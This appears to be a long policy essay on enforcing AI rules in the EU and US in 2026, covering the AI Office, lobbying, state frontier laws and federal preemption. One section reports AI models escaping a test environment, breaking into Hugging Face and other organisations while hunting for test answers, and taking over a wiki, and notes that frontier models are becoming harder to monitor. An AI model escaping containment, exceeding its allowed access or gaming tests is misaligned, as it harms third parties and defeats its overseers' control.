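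Christoph compares the AI Office with the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They opened a case against the social network X within months of the law's duties taking effect, which persuaded other platforms to take the law seriously. But the Commission did not fine X until December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. If AI keeps improving at the pace METR has measured, people might have stopped using a model by the time an equally long case against its developer is decided.

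### Companies help to write the details

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. As in other product safety law, the detail comes from technical standards. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. These are private associations of national standards organisations, and many of the experts who draft the standards work for companies and consultancies. Once the EU officially recognises a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

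It makes sense to involve industry experts because they know how the systems work, but doing so also lets people with an interest in easy standards help decide what the law requires in practice. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, and the committees missed that date. In November 2025, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that CEN and CENELEC had announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. One measure let some drafts skip the final vote if they did well in an earlier one, which saved months but removed a chance to object.

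Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for model developers in consultation with companies and other groups. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying. The investigation found that US companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model developers, while about 350 civil society, academic and European business organisations had more restricted access. Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. Both accounts could be accurate, because developers could have been outnumbered and still had more of the drafters' time.

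*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign but still has to obey the Act, and Christoph notes that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

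### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part that amends the AI Act came into force in July 2026, while a separate bill deals with data protection. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
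|---|---|---|
| Duties on model developers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The rules for high-risk uses will thus begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The EU passed the postponement in only eight months.

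Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban was not in the Commission's November proposal. Lawmakers added it after a scandal around the turn of the year, when users of Grok, the chatbot on X, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The ban took effect within a year of the scandal, which counts in favour of the EU's speed and its ability to correct mistakes. But this was an easy case, because the harm was obvious and few large companies make money from such images.

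### Late standards or successful lobbying?

The innocent explanation for the delay is that Europe was not ready. Without standards, a company selling recruitment software could not be sure what the Act required. Many governments were also late. They had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report that cites a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers. Market surveillance authorities matter because they check AI systems after sale, request documents and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

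Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) offers another explanation, that industry lobbying shaped the Commission's proposed changes. The two groups compared the changes, one provision at a time, with papers that technology companies and their trade associations had sent to officials. They also report that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose 33.6%, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

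Some of the matches are close. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, asked the EU to clarify that data stripped of names is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone from it, and the Commission proposed nearly that. Other matches are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse when a person abuses the right of access, a change the German government had also lobbied for. On automated decisions, the two groups themselves conclude that insurers probably mattered more than Big Tech.

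A comparison of texts can show that companies got something they wanted, but not that they got it because they asked. To show that, we would also need to know how many of their requests the Commission rejected, and who else made the ones it accepted. These examples come from the data protection bill, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act's delay.

The Commission presents the Omnibus as simplification that will make European companies more competitive, and describes its changes to the GDPR as a "face-lift". It justified delaying the AI Act by pointing to the missing standards. Industry groups argued in their submissions that clearer rules would give companies legal certainty, and that AI models need some sensitive data to be accurate and fair. Pressure for a delay came from Europe as well as the United States. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and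 ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause.

The pattern of the delay favours the innocent explanation. The Omnibus postponed the duties that depended on missing standards, but not the duties on model developers, who already had a finished Code of Practice. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not affect the Commission's new powers over these developers. If the largest American AI companies had controlled the process, they would presumably have first postponed the rules aimed at them.

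Unreadiness doesn't explain the timing as well. The standards bodies had already missed their deadline when the European companies wrote their letter, yet a Commission spokesman firmly ruled out a pause that month. Four months later, the Commission proposed one. It may have learned in between that the standards were further behind than it had thought, but it was also under pressure from companies, the German and French governments and the Trump administration. Unreadiness probably explains which duties the EU postponed, while political pressure may explain why the Commission changed its mind.

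The Commission's internal notes from July to November 2025 could help to settle the question, especially if they show whether officials discussed new information about the standards or mainly complaints from companies and governments. The standards committees' minutes could also help, by showing whether lobbying slowed work on the AI standards. In a court document quoted by the two campaign groups, Google described itself as "successful in slowing down and delaying" an earlier EU privacy bill, the ePrivacy Regulation. The Commission gave up on that bill in 2025, eight years after proposing it.

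The Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of the standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and companies still obtain another postponement, unfinished standards will no longer explain the delay.

### What European experts expected

Many specialists had doubted that the EU could keep up. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Policy Delphi held in mid-2024, a survey in several rounds that maps experts' disagreements as well as their agreement. The researchers invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

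In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. None thought it unlikely. Only about a third expected the AI Act's method of sorting uses by risk to remain suitable as general-purpose AI improved.

These percentages come from a very small group, with 18 of 22 people making up the 81%. The 29 who took part may also have been more worried than those who ignored the invitation, and only two of the 22 worked in industry. One respondent rejected the question's premise, arguing that regulation sets the values that new technology must conform to, so it does not need to keep up with each invention.

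The advice from the second round is more useful than the forecast. 84% of respondents rated resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important to keeping the Act effective as AI changed. Resources ranked ahead of the Commission's power to update the rules, and well ahead of a definition of AI broad enough to cover new techniques, even though the EU had put much of its effort into future-proof wording. Respondents also opposed relying on industry to regulate itself through standards and codes, by 80% to 10%.

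### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, two weeks before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Act's drafters had hardly imagined such a case. Faegre Drinker (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and they went looking for the test answers. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

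The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. That duty had applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. (Some American states have reporting duties of their own.)

It is less clear whether the duty covered this incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a technology company might count as harm to property, but nobody had tested that reading.

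The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the New York Times described the incident as a murky area for enforcement for that reason. The exemption fits the unreleased model better than it fits Sol, which was then OpenAI's flagship. It makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but these models harmed another company before the stronger one was released.

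The Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, fills part of the gap by giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that similar incidents in future may not be.

Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, 高 reports. But Herbosch and Bastians write that OpenAI also disclosed it to the AI Office. Benifei may not have known. The Act requires a developer to tell the Office, but no rule requires the Office to tell Parliament at once. Soares quotes an association of small technology companies that complained about Europe's "silence". If officials knew more than they said, the reporting channel worked, but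 Parliament still had no information by which to judge their response.

Two other incidents that came to light later did not clarify the threshold. OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, even though nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the Code made filing easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about the other incident, known as "RubyGems". The Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

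A company that decides for itself which incidents are serious can report only those it is comfortable discussing. A lower reporting threshold would reduce that freedom. Hennis points out that the Code already calls on developers to consider near misses when they reassess their own risks, whereas the Act never mentions them. If developers had to report near misses, the Office could act on a small failure without waiting for a court to punish a large one. However, the Office has few people to read the many additional reports it would receive.

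### What could 36 people do?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole Office.

If ten developers each released four major models a year, 36 people could spend about 11 person-months on each model, provided they did nothing else. That would be enough time to read the developer's safety report closely and repeat some of its tests, but not to test every model thoroughly for hacking ability, biological risks and attempts to escape control. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, therefore urged the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

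The unit could not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during an internal test at OpenAI and only OpenAI could have noticed that the models had got out. Afterwards, the Office could ask for records of the test, hire outside experts to examine OpenAI's safeguards, and order changes if it found a breach. A small staff can do all this if the company cooperates, but if it disputes every request, the same 36 people have to evaluate the evidence while lawyers argue over access.

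The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Fortune reported this expansion as already under way, but according to Soares, the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even with funding, hiring is difficult because people who can test frontier models are scarce and AI companies want to hire them too.

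The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after its new powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected developers to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra safety duties. Before August, Mätzler had found the Office's approach very cooperative.

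In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports this, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Office sent the requests, which concerned the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, after judging that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. A captured regulator would more likely have accepted those documents.

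The Office's other powers are politically riskier to use than asking questions, however. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, the commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up AI regulation, partly because of the economic costs if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was not at the level he wanted.

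The Commission was still collecting answers in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that month, three think tanks urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also called on it to build the capacity to check what developers tell it, because the Act's most demanding duties still rest largely on the companies' own declarations.

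## Congress and the states: who makes American AI law?

No American agency has powers over frontier models like those of the EU's AI Office. Congress has passed narrow AI laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025 against sexual deepfakes, but no general statute on the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on these models. Congress could override those laws, because valid federal law takes priority over state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and the dispute over it has become one of the main obstacles to a federal statute.

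### Why Congress has passed no general law

A bill usually has to pass a committee and then the full chamber in both the House and the Senate. The two chambers must then agree on one text, and the president must sign it. If a bill had an independent 80% chance of clearing each of these six steps, its chance of becoming law would be only 26% (0.8^6). A popular bill is more likely to clear every step, so its real odds may be better, but opponents can still block it at any one of them. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of refusing to end debate.

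A bill can stall even when few companies have a reason to fight it. In January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as having passed only the Senate. A similar bill passed the Senate in 2024 but expired without a House vote. The Take It Down Act, though, became law less than a year after its sponsors first introduced it.

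AI touches so many subjects that Senate committees compete over it, which adds to the delay. In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Cruz had cancelled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

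Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, both members of the Judiciary Committee, were pressing for a vote on another AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two Democratic senators want a special committee to coordinate work on AI. Ben Ray Luján called for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and John Hickenlooper proposed one in a November letter, in which he complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Such a committee could build expertise, but it would also give lobbyists a single group of senators to concentrate on.

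Procedure is only part of the explanation. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the Republican majority largely wanted to promote AI and declined to restrict it. Some members saw no need for a general law, and others would accept one only if it overrode state laws.

### Why agencies cannot easily fill the gap

Federal agencies can make binding rules under existing statutes, but the process is slow. An agency must normally publish a draft, invite comments, answer the important ones and explain its final choice. Opponents can then ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary. Since the 1980s, presidents have also required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules.

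In a 1992 article on the ossification of rulemaking, Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, described how agencies write ever longer justifications to survive lawsuits, or avoid making rules at all. After defeats in court, the federal car safety agency turned from setting standards for new cars towards recalling defective ones. A 2012 study by Congress's audit office found that the workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to finish a significant standard.

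McGarity's account doesn't fit every agency. Jason and Susan Yackee later studied decades of federal rulemaking and found that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. Both may be right, because most rules are routine and attract little opposition. A rule that restricted the largest AI companies would probably take longer.

The federal government has tried once to make developers report on their largest AI models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered them to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a permanent rule and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

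A finished rule is also more vulnerable in court than it once was. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

If Congress required safety tests for "frontier models" without defining the term, and an agency applied the requirement to a small model as capable as much larger ones, the developer could sue. Before 2024, the agency needed only a reasonable interpretation to win, but now it has to persuade the judge that its interpretation is the best one. Two courts might also disagree, leaving the rule uncertain until a higher court settled it.

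Congress can avoid much of this problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term or set a standard, which *Loper Bright* still allows. But this requires lawmakers to foresee which terms will need updating. *Loper Bright* also restrains captured agencies, since judges no longer have to accept a lenient reading that suits the industry. In *Chevron*, the Court upheld a Reagan-era interpretation that made it easier for factories to avoid pollution reviews.

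### Can the government license models or classify research?

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits even a clear statute. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning rules that require official permission before speaking or publishing.

In the 1990s, the government required a licence to export encryption software, which included publishing the code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his code. The court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* left no binding precedent.

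A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, could argue that they are speech, like Bernstein's code. The government could reply that people seldom read weights to learn an idea, and mostly run them to make a machine work. The government's case would be stronger still against a company that keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, because a licence would then regulate a service. Prompt court review would also help the government's case, and the Senate negotiators' draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court.

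Research papers have much stronger protection than products. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most research at private AI companies. The Atomic Energy Act goes further, restricting some information about nuclear weapons even if a private person worked it out independently. In 1979, a federal judge used that law to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case months later, after other publications had printed similar information. A comparable law for AI would be harder to defend in court because it would have to cover a far wider field, much of it useful for harmless purposes.

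Mandatory disclosure burdens companies less, but they can challenge it as compelled speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A duty to describe safety tests is more factual, so it has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

### Emergency powers instead of a statute

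In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The Trump administration briefly considered requiring review of such models before release, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS.

Ten days after Trump signed that order, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a model of the same class. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) explains that this in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The government acted quickly, but it used powers written for other purposes and gave the company no hearing. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects more such improvised decisions if Congress does nothing. Officials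 would have wide discretion to favour or punish a company, and outsiders would have little chance to find out why.

### What California and New York removed

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote both of the state's main frontier AI bills. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom signed the second, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

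| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of those models | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
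| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |

The largest change was from requiring developers to prevent harm to requiring them to disclose risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. It would also have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Neither duty is in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the newer bills focus more on transparency and less on liability. Under these laws, developers must publish a safety framework explaining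 how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The fines fell sharply too. For a model that used $100 million of computation, SB 1047 would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which a company with just enough revenue to fall under the main duties takes in about every 18 hours. Penalties for several violations can add up, but a fine of this size is unlikely to change a large developer's plans.

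Industry pressure may have caused these changes. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. But SB 53 has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so this objection cannot explain why he accepted it. Its lighter duties are a more likely reason.

Lighter duties do not prove capture, however. SB 1047's critics included academics and members of Congress as well as companies. Developers of free, open models feared being punished for what other people did with modified copies. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for future bills without taking a position on particular ones. SB 53 followed the report's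 emphasis on transparency.

The removal of audits is harder to explain as learning from experts, because the same study favoured outside evaluation of models. California's legislators added compulsory audits to SB 53 in July 2025, then took them out before passing it. New York removed them from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition", and also dropped the whistleblower protections that the California experts had recommended. These changes suggest that companies influenced the final texts, but Illinois kept compulsory audits in its 2026 law, SB 315.

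### Do the state laws work?

The revenue and computing tests spare small companies but may miss dangerous models. CSIS reports that in May 2026, the research group Epoch AI counted only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Mythos was not among them, although its hacking ability had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Epoch can only estimate training computation from the information it has, so Mythos may still have exceeded that threshold. But if a law's coverage depends on a number that outsiders cannot check, they cannot be sure which companies it covers.

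The state laws are weaker on enforcement than on disclosure. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. In Illinois, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be undemanding. The law gives no agency an explicit power to set stricter rules for them. Bullock thinks state governments lack the staff and experience to regulate such a technical industry, and he doesn't blame the laws' drafters.

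Still, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a test bed that can build the evidence for later regulation. The American Enterprise Institute also defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. When a company publishes a framework, the public can hold it to what it promised, but this is a weak constraint if the company promised little.

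### The fight over preemption

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into a budget bill, which the Senate could pass without 60 votes. Negotiators tried to shorten it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The margin overstates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it once he could no longer win. Still, the many technology companies and investors who had wanted Congress to override state AI laws were defeated.

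Republican leaders made another unsuccessful attempt at preemption in November 2025. They considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. The order could not repeal those laws, because a president needs a statute or a court ruling to do that. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its own AI law the following year.

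The next attempt to block state AI laws came in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn much of SB 53 into federal law, require audits by licensed companies, and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, $100 million a year. Large developers would face fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. In return, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

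The scope of that phrase caused most of the dispute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. Laws on how people use AI would survive, but such a law can also affect development. If a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example, a company may have to train its model differently.

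Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's effect as well as its wording. He cites a 2012 Supreme Court case. Congress had barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court struck down the ban because its effect was to regulate slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, the draft could displace part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps some states' chatbot laws for children.

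The three-year freeze would also block laws that states had not yet written. If METR's trend held, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold in that time. If the length doubled only once a year, it would still grow eightfold. The draft would let the Commerce Department update some rules in the meantime, but a department that did not want to act could leave them unchanged. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

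Bullock therefore considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing in its current form. He would support narrower preemption because he thinks only the federal government has the capacity to regulate frontier AI well, and it needs years to build the expertise. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposes the exchange more firmly. He told Roll Call that it would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling.

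Congress had several competing proposals by the end of November 2026:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act | National standards intended to avoid a patchwork of state rules | Introduced in the House, July |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Would override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September, no published text |
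| SAFE AI Act | States may keep or pass stronger rules | Outline, November |

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after releasing the June draft, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments vary with the size of the developer.

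Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act. It would include safety frameworks, fines and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy wants her state, Utah, to be able to set its own safeguards, so the dispute over preemption does not split neatly along party lines.

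### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Senate Democrats are already debating how to set AI rules quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Trahan argues that the party cannot wait for the 2028 presidential election (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026).

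Even with a majority, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass a bill. Hickenlooper put their possible strength at up to 56 senators, so they would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take at least 11, plus two-thirds of the House. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration, which favours a hands-off policy. A bill that Trump would sign would probably have to include some preemption, while many Democrats want to protect state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) therefore expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks that a federal standard has become possible.

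Congress can investigate more easily than it can legislate. From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or testify) without the president's approval or 60 Senate votes. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists AI companies and the White House's ties to industry among the planned subjects. These investigations could make lawmakers less dependent on what companies choose to tell them, although a company can fight a subpoena in court for months.

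### Can the states protect the country from a captured Congress?

James Madison, one of the Constitution's authors, argued in 1788 that dividing power between the national government and the states would give people a "double security". In AI policy, a company that persuades Congress to do nothing still has to deal with the states. Suppose five large states each consider a strong AI bill, and the industry has an 80% chance of defeating it in each. If the results are independent, the industry has only a 33% chance of defeating all five (0.8^5). Supporters therefore benefit from having several states to try, whereas a bill in Congress has to pass several steps and opponents can stop it at any of them.

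States' decisions about AI law are not really independent, because the same few companies lobby everywhere and legislators copy one another. Even so, California kept trying to regulate AI after its governor vetoed SB 1047, and Illinois required audits after two larger states had dropped them. A law in one large state can also influence companies nationwide, because few developers would give up their customers there. This lets one state make up for inaction elsewhere, but it also subjects people in other states to rules made by legislators they did not elect.

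States can learn from each other as well. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act copied some of its transparency provisions from SB 53 almost word for word. We will soon be able to see whether a 72-hour deadline produces more useful incident reports than a 15-day one. Such experiments are less informative about catastrophes, which are too rare for one state's record to show that its safeguards worked.

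The cost of complying with different state rules depends on how they differ. A company can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one, the three frontier laws share most of their text, and large developers can afford the extra paperwork. The problem would be more serious if one state required what another prohibited, or if small companies had to check hundreds of laws on every use of AI. These are good reasons for national rules on some subjects, but not for blocking state laws where Congress has no rule of its own.

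Federalism also has a weakness that Madison recognised in 1787, which is that one faction can more easily dominate a small political community. Many state legislators work part-time and have few staff, so they rely more on outside drafts. In 2019, *USA Today* and two partner newsrooms found that state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills over eight years that were copied largely from model texts, many of them written by industry groups. California's legislature has more staff than most, but the state collects a great deal of income tax from technology workers and investors, which gives its leaders a reason to keep technology companies happy. Its governor was also able to stop SB 1047 on his own. Super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums, have also targeted state legislators such as Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor.

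States cannot run a national export control system, negotiate with China or direct the armed forces, and they have less access than the federal government to classified intelligence about threats. A federal law is therefore necessary even if every state legislates well.

If Congress may be captured, a federal AI law is safer as a floor that states can exceed than as a ceiling. Companies that persuaded Congress to pass a weak ceiling would remove stronger rules in every state with a single victory. With a weak floor, California and Illinois would keep their stronger rules, and the companies would have to win again in each state.

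## Industry influence and the 2026 election money

The quality of a federal AI law depends on the Congress that writes it, and AI companies have worked hard to influence Congress. Wei, Ezell and colleagues report in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. These figures show how much effort the companies put into lobbying, but not whether it changed the law.

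### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By this definition, a company that talks officials into a good rule has not captured them, and neither has a company whose lobbying fails. A bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence does not count either.

In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them American, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. They showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

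| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research centres that then depend on the company |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts from outside industry as out of date |
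| Media capture | 7 | Influencing how journalists cover AI |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |

A former congressional staffer said that companies set the agenda in meetings by focusing on technical details, which they know far more about than officials do. The staffer compared this to disputing military strategy with generals who produce all the statistics.

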